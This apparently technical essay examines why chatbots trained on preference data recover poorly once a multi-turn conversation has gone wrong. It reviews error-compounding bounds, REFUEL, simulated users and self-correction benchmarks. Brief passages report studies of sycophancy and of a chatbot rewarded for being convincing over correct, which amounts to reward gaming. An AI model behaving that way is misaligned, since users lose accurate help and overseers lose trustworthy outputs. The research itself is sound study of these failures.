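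## Whether the collected contexts match those the trained model meets

A chatbot in use continues from its own earlier responses, but in training it often continues from responses it didn't write. For reinforcement learning at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had the chatbot write only one response to each collected context, so it wasn't trained to continue from what it had just written. Sparrow, which generated both sides of some of its training dialogues, is a partial exception.

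*Covariate shift* is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. In dialogue, the inputs are contexts, which can differ in who wrote the earlier responses, whether a rater filtered them, and how the user reacted to them.

The difference matters when the model generalises poorly beyond the contexts it has seen, because each weak response then produces another unfamiliar context. It does no harm if the model has learned a good response to every context.

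### How errors can grow with the square of the length

The classical result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. If a program learns to steer from an expert's driving, most of its examples come from the middle of the road. After one bad turn it is near the edge, where it has few examples, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, as

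cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, and ε is the average chance that the learner chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert reaches.

The bound contains T² because an early mistake can make every later step go wrong. Suppose the chance of a mistake is ε at every step, and every step after a mistake is also bad. A mistake at the first step produces T bad steps, one at the second produces T − 1, and so on, for an average of at most εT(T + 1)/2 bad steps. The bound of T²ε is about twice as large because it covers the worst case, where all the mistakes come at the first step.

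With ε at 2 percent, the constant-rate formula gives at most 0.3 bad steps over 5 turns and 4.2 over 20. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.4.

This is an upper limit. It assumes nothing about how the learner behaves in unfamiliar situations, so it has to allow for complete failure there. Some problems come close to this limit. In one that Ross and colleagues cite, a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to work from its own predictions. If its error rate in training is 2 percent, their formula for this case gives 3.3 expected mistakes over 20 steps.

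The extra cost grows linearly with T only if the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that the learner itself reaches and its mistakes are recoverable. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a chatbot that has misread a request, u is small because a good assistant can answer the right question one turn later. It is large if the user has already acted on bad advice, and if u is as large as T, the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, meets the first condition by having an expert label the situations the learner reaches.

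More recent theory suggests that quadratic growth is avoidable even with fixed recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Language models normally train with this loss too. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper proves that

D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

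where D is the Hellinger distance between the learner's complete runs and the expert's (zero if they are identical), N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of a run does not appear. The result only works if one of the N policies matches the expert, which is a strong assumption when a small model imitates a large one.

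None of this transfers directly to preference data, which have no expert and often no good response. But the distinction between accuracy on the collected contexts and accuracy on the model's own contexts is still useful, because a developer who measures only the first can't tell how well the model will do over a whole conversation.

### REFUEL and training on the model's own conversations

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on contexts it has produced itself. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

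1. The current chatbot talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different responses to the same context.
3. It continues the conversation from each response to the end.
4. A preference model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot so that the change in its relative preference for the first response matches the difference between the two scores.

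For responses y and y′ in context s, step 5 fits

(1/η) · [log(new(y|s)/old(y|s)) − log(new(y′|s)/old(y′|s))] ≈ score after y − score after y′

where "old" and "new" are the chatbot's probabilities before and after the update and η controls the size of the step. The score difference is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much better the conversation goes after y. The usual collection loop can't provide this estimate, because nothing follows the rejected response.

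Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly reasoning tasks, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 played the user. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

The table shows how often the trained model won at each turn. All five versions use the same kind of update. In the first row, both the earlier turns and the two responses came from existing dialogues, but in the other rows the chatbot wrote the responses.

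| Earlier turns came from | Training looked at | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dialogues | Last response | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% |
| Existing dialogues | Last response | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Existing dialogues | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| The chatbot itself | Last response | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
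| The chatbot itself (REFUEL) | Rest of the conversation | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

The most informative comparison is between REFUEL and the third row, because both continue two responses to the end but take their contexts from different sources. REFUEL's win rate is about 5 points higher over turns three to five and slightly lower at turn one. The second and fourth rows also differ in the source of their contexts, but both were trained on only the last response. There, using the chatbot's own contexts adds 6 points over the same turns. The gain was 2.8 and 4.9 points with two other update rules.

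Covariate shift would produce that pattern, since a first-turn context contains no assistant response and later ones contain more and more. But the training sets also differed in length. The existing dialogues were mostly short. In the third row's training set, 54 percent had a single turn and 3 percent had five, whereas each length made up about 20 percent of REFUEL's set. REFUEL therefore trained on roughly six times as many five-turn conversations, which could by itself explain why it did better on late turns. Its worse results on turn one also suggest that length mattered, because contexts written by someone else can't explain them. A fair test would give both versions the same mix of lengths.

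With 500 prompts, each win rate also has a margin of error of about 4 points. A declining win rate isn't specific to fixed contexts. The 70B Llama model received none of this training, yet its win rate fell from 70.4 percent at turn one to 55.4 percent at turn five, possibly because long transcripts were harder for GPT-4 to tell apart. The REFUEL model had a higher win rate than the Llama model at turns four and five, but a lower average.

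A second experiment is more relevant because it used Anthropic's data. It kept the users' messages as people had written them, but the chatbot wrote its own responses between them. REFUEL won 82.8 percent of comparisons with the original model, against 78.6 percent for a version that started from a collected context and took account of the rest of the conversation. Training on the chatbot's own contexts but only on the last response gave 80.2 percent. These differences are small for 500 prompts. The training set, with 156,000 examples, is also too large to be helpfulness data alone, so it must include red-teaming conversations, which continued from the worse response. The experiment therefore doesn't show how contexts that continue from the better response affect a model.

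Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy if its training reaches every context that policy reaches. The guarantee weakens as the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a context and how often training does grows. In the usual loop, a response that wins 10 percent of its comparisons enters the context a fifth as often as the sampling model writes it, so the ratio for that model is 5 after one such response and 25 after two. If a response never wins, the ratio is infinite and a guarantee of this kind no longer applies.

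### When the simulated user is wrong

A chatbot can only produce its own contexts in training if someone answers it. If that someone is a language model, the contexts contain a different mismatch. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound for each problem. For a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, the bound for fixed contexts is

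difference in total reward ≤ R · [H·ε₀ + (H − 1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε(last)]

R is the largest reward per turn, and each ε measures how much the trained model's responses in the collected contexts differ from those of the model that wrote the data. The bound for simulated users has the same form, with each ε replaced by a δ that measures how much the simulated user's replies differ from a real user's. If the errors are equal at every turn, the multiplier is H(H + 1)/2, which is 15 for five turns and 55 for ten.

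The first bound does not prove the paper's claim that errors compound quadratically under training on fixed contexts. It only limits how much the trained model's performance can differ, in either direction, from that of the model that produced the data. Developers want a difference if it is an improvement, and a large ε could mean that the new model is much better. Quadratic growth also depends on a reward at every turn. In the experiments, the reward comes only at the end, so the same argument gives R · (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε(last)), which grows in proportion to the number of turns.

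The experiments used Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, in conversations of up to seven rounds. The chatbot helped a user either solve a maths problem or edit a document. Maths scores are the percentage of correct final answers. Editing scores are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences the final document shares with a reference version. Each test had 200 problems and three runs, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation.

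| Training | Maths | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed contexts | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Conversations with a prompted user model | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Conversations with a calibrated user model | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Training on conversations with a prompted user model helped in maths but made editing worse than no training. The abstract's claim that interactive training significantly outperforms fixed contexts is therefore true of only one of the two tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that uncalibrated user models tend to accept flawed work, which rewards a chatbot for being convincing instead of correct. In editing, the bad user model evidently hurt the chatbot more than training on its own contexts helped it.

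The researchers calibrated the user model by training it on the user's side of recorded conversations. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, played the user in those conversations, although the paper describes the calibration as grounding the simulation in human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the maths answers. The chatbot trained with the calibrated user had therefore practised with an imitation of the model used to test it, so the gain over training with the prompted user may not carry over to people.

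The interactive versions also differ from the fixed-context one in how they assign credit. A response to a fixed context has no later turns, so the chatbot gets no credit for where it leads, while in the interactive versions the final outcome counts towards every response in the conversation. The 4.3-point gain in maths could therefore come from either the contexts or the credit for later turns. No version here gives credit for later turns while keeping the old contexts, as Gao and colleagues' third row does.

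These experiments make it plausible that chatbots do somewhat better in later turns after training on conversations that include their own earlier replies. The improvement is a few points, measured mostly with simulated users and small models. Neither paper varied which candidate response the conversation continued from.

### How selection can reduce the mismatch

Training is meant to make the model write the kind of response raters pick, so contexts filtered by raters may resemble those the trained model will meet. The case for concern depends on the assumption that they don't. If training reproduced the raters' selection exactly, the trained model's conversations would have the same distribution as the collected ones, given the same users. With the selected responses treated as the data to match, every ε in Wang and colleagues' first bound would then be zero.

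In the running failure-rate example, the sampling model fails 10 percent of the time, so 34 percent of its four-turn contexts contain a failure. A perfect rater reduces that to 3.9 percent. If the trained model fails only 2 percent of the time, 7.8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴) of its own contexts contain a failure, which is much nearer to the 3.9 percent in selected conversations than to the 34 percent in unselected ones. A developer who continued each conversation with a response chosen by coin flip, instead of the preferred one, would therefore train the model on contexts that contain failures far more often than its own do.

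In this example, the selected contexts match more closely if the trained model fails less than about 5 percent of the time. If the rater misjudges 20 percent of mixed pairs, 17 percent of the collected contexts contain a failure, and the limit rises to about 7 percent. The reply is therefore strong for a good model in short conversations, but it weakens in several situations.

Failure rates can differ widely between users even when the average is 2 percent. Suppose nine users in ten ask questions on which the model fails 0.5 percent of the time, and the tenth asks questions on which it fails 15.5 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, and 6.7 percent of all four-turn contexts contain a failure, but for the users with hard questions the figure is 49 percent. How well the collected data prepare a model for these users depends on whether the raters asked similar questions, and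 about 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early data.

If a model fails on 2 percent of its turns, 45 percent of contexts contain a failure after 30 assistant turns. The conversations Anthropic collected typically produced about four comparisons, so they include hardly any contexts of that length, with or without failures. A dataset of short conversations can't match the contexts of long ones, even if its failure rate per turn is the same as the trained model's.

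**Failures the raters missed.** Training on preferences does little to reduce errors that raters don't see. In the earlier example of a rater who overlooks the problem in 40 percent of turns, unrecognised failures stay at 4 percent of responses. Even if the trained model eliminated every other kind of failure, 15 percent of its four-turn contexts would still contain one of these. That is close to the share in the collected data, but the user messages that follow the failures differ. A rater who missed a bug in some code carries on, whereas a user who runs the code comes back with an error message, so the trained model has to respond to complaints that the collected data don't contain.

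Contexts with a similar failure rate can also differ in other ways. Choosing the better of two responses moves the contexts away from the sampling model's by at most 0.19 nats per turn. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with Anthropic's data, the trained models reached a divergence of 16 to 18 from their starting point. Even if that figure covers a whole dialogue, training changed the chatbots far more than a rater's choices change the contexts. The new model's responses may be longer or more cautious than anything in the data, and its later contexts will include those responses.

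### Collecting again with newer models

A developer can keep contexts current by collecting new data with each new model. Anthropic did this for about five weeks, using a method Bai and colleagues call iterated online training. They collected new comparisons with the best chatbot they could train, added these to the existing data, retrained the preference models and the chatbot, and repeated the process.

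The team wanted the preference models to score the highest-quality responses more accurately. A chatbot's responses score higher and higher during training, and the preference models had been trained on few examples that good. Newer contexts were a by-product, because the better chatbot also wrote the earlier turns. The team deployed models from several stages of training at the same time, partly because it worried that reinforcement learning makes a chatbot's responses less varied.

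The final preference model predicted raters' choices with 74 percent accuracy on comparisons from the original models, 70 percent on those from rejection sampling, and 67 percent on those from the updated chatbots. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. This is probably right, but other causes could produce the same decline. The updated chatbots contributed only 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, compared with 44,000 and 52,000 for the other two groups, so the preference model had the least training data from the group where it was least accurate. The contexts also changed, and nobody separated the effect of the contexts from that of the candidate responses.

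To test whether fresh data help, the team trained two chatbots with identical settings on helpfulness datasets of the same size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the original models, and the other had about 15,000 from each of the three groups. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture, so its advantage can't come from more data or better settings.

This is good evidence for collecting data again, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the contexts. The mixture had better candidate responses, more varied models and newer contexts, and each chatbot was also trained on prompts from its own dataset. The evaluation also hides part of the problem. Crowdworkers talked to two chatbots at once and compared their responses at every turn. If those conversations continued from the preferred response, as in Anthropic's usual interface, a chatbot rarely had to continue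 from one of its own bad answers.

Repeated collection updates the model that writes the contexts, but raters still choose which responses continue the dialogue. The table shows the share of four-turn contexts that contain a failure when sampling from the old model, which fails 10 percent of the time, and from the trained model, which fails 2 percent of the time. The last row assumes a perfect rater and a correlation of 0.5 between the two candidates' failures.

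| Conditions | Old model (10%) | Updated model (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| One response per turn | 34% | 7.8% |
| Best of two, perfect rater | 3.9% | 0.16% |
| Best of two, rater wrong in 20% of mixed pairs | 17% | 3.3% |
| Best of two, shared failures | 20% | 4.0% |

In use, the trained model has a failure in 7.8 percent of its four-turn contexts. With a perfect rater and independent failures, the updated collection matches these contexts worse than the old one did, because the chance that both candidates fail falls with the square of the failure rate. In the two more realistic rows, it matches better but still contains about half as many failure states as the model will produce. Only the continuation rule in the first row, which ignores the rater's choice, removes the gap.

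Anthropic kept the old data in the mixture, which partly compensates for this. But those data contain the old model's mistakes, and a newer model may have stopped making most of them and started making others, such as subtler errors in longer answers.

### What accuracy by turn can reveal

The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' preference models was nearly constant after the first exchange, but this doesn't rule out covariate shift. Raters had filtered the test conversations in the same way as the training conversations, so there was no shift between the two sets to detect.

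Such a test could also miss a serious weakness. Suppose the preference model is right 70 percent of the time in contexts without a failure and no better than chance in contexts with one. If 3.9 percent of the contexts at the fifth turn contain a failure, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points, which is easy to miss on a graph. If 34 percent contain one, it falls by almost 7 points.

The held-out set appears to have included red-teaming conversations, where later contexts often contain harmful responses. The constant accuracy is therefore somewhat more reassuring about continuing after a harmful response than after an ordinary mistake. Even there, it only measures how well the preference model ranks the candidates the sampling model wrote, not whether the chatbot would respond well.

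A better test would report accuracy separately for contexts with and without an earlier failure. To detect a drop in accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 360 comparisons from each kind of context (at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). Getting that many with an earlier failure would take about 9,000 fifth-turn comparisons if conversations continue from a perfect rater's choice, but only about 1,000 if they continue from a random response.

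## Whether conversations that have gone wrong are missing from the data

The earlier calculations suggest that continuing from the preferred response keeps many failure states out of preference data. This harms a chatbot only if failure states are in fact rare in the data, the trained model handles them badly, and it does so because they are rare. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A model might recover poorly for reasons unrelated to how raters' conversations continued, or recover well because it learned to in another part of its training.

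### Counting failure states

The direct way to measure how rare these conversations are would be to sample contexts from a preference dataset and check every earlier assistant response for errors. About 400 contexts would be enough to estimate a share near 10 percent to within three points. The checkers would have to be more careful than the original raters, or they would miss the same errors. None of the studies cited here reports such a count for preferences collected turn by turn, so the shares given earlier, such as 3.9 and 17 percent, are still calculated from assumed failure rates.

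The closest substitute comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which counts words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets that developers use to turn a language model into a chatbot. These words often mark the point where a writer notices a mistake. The table shows how many of them an example contains.

| Dataset | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 |
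| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

The last two datasets consist of text written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their examples are longer, which explains some of the difference but probably not a median of 170 against zero.

This is a rough count of failure states. "But" and "However" are common in text that corrects nothing, while an apology such as "Sorry, you're right" contains none of the words. A larger problem is that many failure states in preference data probably contain an error that the rater missed and nobody corrected, so a count of words that mark corrections would not detect them.

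The OpenAssistant figures also suggest that the continuation rule isn't the main reason corrections are rare. OpenAssistant's volunteers probably followed up on replies before anyone had ranked them, yet correction words are as scarce there as in the other chat datasets. Tsui attributes the scarcity to people preferring polished answers over answers that include a mistake and its correction, both when they write examples and when they compare responses. That preference would keep visible corrections rare under any continuation rule.

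### The same error in two places

Tsui's main experiment is about behaviour. A chatbot might correct a user who claims that basil needs watering twice a day, yet fail to correct the same claim in its own answer. To test for this, Tsui planted identical errors in two places. In one version the error is in the user's message and the model writes a reply. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own response and the model carries on writing from there. If it corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as

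blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The average over 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5 percent. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer on the three test sets. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the model's incorrect text.

| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in model's response | Same, with "Wait" added |
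|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, errors that models had made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

A single word closes most of the gap, so the models could usually find these errors but didn't check for them. In one Llama and one Qwen model, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on whether an error is in the user's text or the model's. Shifting the Llama model's activity towards the pattern for user text raised its accuracy after its own errors in school maths from 1.9 to 25.8 percent.

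Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5 percent, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better after their own errors than after the user's.

The test is limited as evidence about conversations because it has the model continue an unfinished response. In a conversation that has gone wrong, the user has usually written another message, and the model starts a new response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of whether a new turn has begun.

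Planted errors may also be easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and presented them to the models as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to correct many of the others. Tsui therefore warns against reading the 64.5 percent as an estimate of how often chatbots fail to correct themselves in use.

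### Errors planted in a long history

Transcripts of ordinary conversations are poor evidence on whether one error causes the next, because failures also cluster on hard questions. The model from the earlier example always fails on one question in 19. If it answers the same question twice, the second answer fails 55 percent of the time when the first failed and 5 percent of the time when the first did not. In a log, one failure would seem to make another eleven times as likely, although the first answer had no effect on the second.

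Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by writing the conversation history themselves. They gave a model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong totals and measured how often it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They counted an update as correct even if the previous total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically produce a new one.

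Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they too got worse when the history contained some. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

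Alibaba's Qwen3 models did not have this problem in thinking mode, in which they reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without a thinking mode, removing earlier turns from the context helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

The task is artificial, and the model recovers just by doing the next sum correctly. It doesn't have to identify the earlier error, point it out to the user or repair any damage. Sinha and colleagues report the same effect on three agent benchmarks, which are more realistic and test models that carry out tasks in several steps.

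### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) let conversations go wrong through the models' own mistakes. They split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a database query, into several messages. In one example, the first message asks how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A model that answers after the first message has to make up the rest.

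A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran every combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower than when they received the complete instruction at once. Combining the pieces into a single message lowered their scores by only about 5 percent, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. The 39 percent drop occurred even though a right answer at any turn ended the conversation and counted as a success.

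A model's best runs on a task got only a little worse, with the 90th percentile score falling by 16 percent. But the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same model could do well in one run and badly in another on the same request. Laban and colleagues observed that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing information, and then relied on their own wrong answers after that information had arrived.

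According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent, down from 39. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method on five models. All of them did worse when the request arrived in pieces:

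| Model | Points lost (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared with the 39 and 33 percent figures. In the table, two of the newer models lost less than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost slightly more. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests, but Luna had the smallest loss.

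### Conversations that an older model handled badly

Developers can also start a model in the middle of a real conversation that has already gone wrong. In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic describes such a test for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the assistant's side, sometimes poorly, and the newer model had to continue as if those responses were its own. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately in this test and in two easier ones.

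| Model | Single message with clear risk | Scenarios over several turns | An older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages but differ by 55 points when they continue an older model's conversation. Differences between columns mean less because each test used different situations, and Opus 4.5 even scored higher on the older conversations than on the multi-turn scenarios.

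Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the models ranked in the opposite order. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10 percent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37 percent. This test used a broad set of old conversations rather than only those with inappropriate responses, so its scores aren't comparable with those for self-harm. Anthropic says the models ranked this way because it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

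How often a model changes course to recover a conversation depends on its abilities and on how much contradiction its developer thinks users will accept.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model behaved similarly to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, over several turns. In some conversations about reducing harm, Opus 5's responses were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. The comparison with Opus 4.8 covers whole conversations, so it can't show whether recovery from a bad start has improved further since Opus 4.5.

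### Other explanations for poor recovery

Models might recover poorly from conversations that have gone wrong because they imitate the context, even if no such conversations are missing from the preference data. A language model learns to continue text consistently before raters see any of its responses, and Sinha and colleagues' results are what one would expect if that tendency persists. Anthropic gives the same reason for the difficulty of its own test, which it compares to steering a ship that is already moving. On this view, examples of recovery in preference data might counteract the tendency even though a lack of them did not cause it.

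Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier responses matter when a user spreads a request over several messages. They replaced every earlier response with the word "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again, and had the model write a new final answer. Among tasks with a right or wrong outcome, 303 of 595 failures turned into successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes turned into failures. The success rate rose from 69 to 75 percent.

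Some of these reversals are presumably due to chance, since a failure can only improve on a second attempt and a success can only get worse. Li and colleagues used the least random setting, but models can still give different answers from run to run. In a related experiment, they repeated 60 of the replacements that had changed the score most, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

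However, this can't explain the average gain over all tasks, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Shorter contexts don't explain it either. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points with a single "Acknowledged" and 6.8 points when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original response.

The five models lost 18.6 points on average when requests arrived in pieces, and blanking all their earlier responses recovered only about 15 percent of that loss. This is a net figure, because old responses can also be useful. Blanking them raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to outside tools but lowered scores by 13.3 points on programming tasks, where a model may need its earlier draft.

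Li and colleagues also blanked one response at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one of these changes improved the result, though with about six attempts per conversation, some of the improvements will be due to chance. More than half of the changes had no effect, and the effect of blanking a response barely depended on how far it was from the end of the conversation.

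Much of the trouble may come from the requests themselves. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from miscommunication about what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. In a related test by Laban and colleagues, the user gave a request in pieces, then repeated all of it in a final message, and the model tried once more. The table shows the average scores of two models on four of the tasks.

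| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the request closes about half of the gap. That half fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, since the models could do more of the tasks once the user's request was clearly stated. The other half is harder to explain this way, because the last message contains the complete request and the models still score 14 to 18 points lower than they do without the earlier conversation. This is some of the best evidence that a bad start does lasting damage, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the models' wrong answers from that of everything else in the context.

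A simpler explanation, that the data lacks long conversations of any kind, can't account for failures in the second turn, although Anthropic's early conversations were certainly short. Laban and colleagues split 31 of their tasks into two to eight pieces and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the largest models handled 100 turns almost perfectly if the history was free of errors. Smaller models got worse by turn 100 even with a correct history, so length evidently matters for them.

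Preference data could also do harm by rewarding only the next response. In the earlier example about visas, a guess beats a clarifying question, which would teach a model to answer too soon. Laban and colleagues saw models do this. The problem differs from the usual complaint that the data leave out failures, because here the data cause them. Adding failure states to the data would not stop a model from guessing, so this problem would need a different remedy.

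Gao and colleagues' experiments with REFUEL offer weak support, because giving a response credit for the rest of the conversation improved results in later turns by only a few points.

### Why the continuation rule is hard to blame

None of these studies varied the continuation rule. Laban, Sinha, Li and their colleagues all took trained models and changed the context during the test. To vary the rule, they would have had to collect preferences twice and train a model on each dataset, as in the cleaner test of Anthropic's red-teaming described earlier. That is far more expensive than running prompts through existing models.

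Tsui came closest to testing whether something in the training data causes the blind spot. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of a reasoning model's text, which is full of corrections. This reduced the blind spot by 76 percent on average. The model's accuracy after its own errors rose from 13.6 to 61.9 percent on trivial questions and from 1.9 to 36.3 percent in school maths. Over 98 percent of the examples weren't about maths, so what the model learned from other subjects carried over to maths.

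The reduction in the blind spot is slightly overstated, because accuracy after the user's errors fell by about 10 points on both test sets, which shrinks the gap by itself. If that accuracy had not changed, the blind spot would still have fallen from 83 to 22 percent on trivial questions and from 97 to 44 percent in school maths.

So the composition of training data can affect whether a model corrects itself, and a few thousand examples are enough to make a large difference. But in these examples, a model corrects its own mistakes within a single response. None of them continues a conversation from a response that a rater didn't choose, and the experiment involved no preferences. The result supports the general idea that models recover better after training on examples of recovery, but it doesn't show that the continuation rule is why their earlier training data had so few.

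Reasoning models are the main evidence against the simple explanation that models recover poorly because preference data lacks failure states. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, even if the model made many mistakes before reaching it. During this training, a model often has to continue from its own mistakes, so it encounters many failure states that no rater chose or rejected. If this training is why Qwen3 in thinking mode ignores wrong totals in its history, a gap in preference data matters little once another stage of training fills it.

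Sinha and colleagues point out another possibility: Qwen3 may approach each turn more independently because its earlier reasoning is removed from the context. Models can also get the benefit without reinforcement learning on their own outputs. Two Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 had blind spots 84 percent smaller, on average, than the Llama models that Tsui compared them with.

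Reasoning didn't help models handle requests split across several messages. In Laban and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 kept 64 percent of its single-message score and R1 kept 61 percent, compared with an average of 61 percent for all 15 models. The reasoning models' longer responses contained more assumptions, and Laban and colleagues suspect this made it harder for the models to distinguish those assumptions from what the user had asked for. A model can therefore be good at catching arithmetic mistakes and still continue from a misunderstanding of the request.

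Anthropic's results are no easier to trace to the continuation rule. The company does not attribute the rise from 36 to 91 percent between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 to any change in how it continues conversations during collection. It says it trains this behaviour with both human preferences and data based on its own ideas about how Claude should act, and either could have produced the improvement. Its 2022 red-teaming data, by contrast, contained many failure states, and the models it trained on that data learned to refuse rather than negotiate.

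## Ways to collect and train on conversations that have gone wrong

Developers can add failure states to the training data without first establishing whether the continuation rule caused the problem. They can change the rule, have people or models write recoveries from bad responses, let a stronger model take over after the trained model makes a mistake, or restart training from stored contexts. The source of the failures matters because a deployed chatbot has to recover from its own mistakes, which may not be the ones a researcher thought of.

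### Continuing from the rejected response at random

The easiest change is to continue from the rejected response with a fixed probability p. If the rater makes no errors, the earlier formula for the failure rate per turn still applies, with p in place of the rater's error rate.

Researchers can correct for the overrides with the weights described earlier, which in general are 0.5/(1 − p) for a continuation from a chosen response and 0.5/p for one from a rejected response. The weights average 1, but their average square is 0.25/[p(1 − p)] per turn, which is above 1 unless p is 0.5. After T turns, n conversations therefore carry about as much information as

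n · [4p(1 − p)]^T

conversations from a coin flip. The table applies this to 1,000 conversations in the running example, where 10 percent of responses fail.

| Chance of continuing from the rejected response | Contexts with a failure after 4 turns | Conversations with an override in 4 turns | Worth in coin-flip conversations, 4 turns | Same, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 34% | 17 | less than 1 |
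| 20% | 17% | 59% | 168 | 28 |
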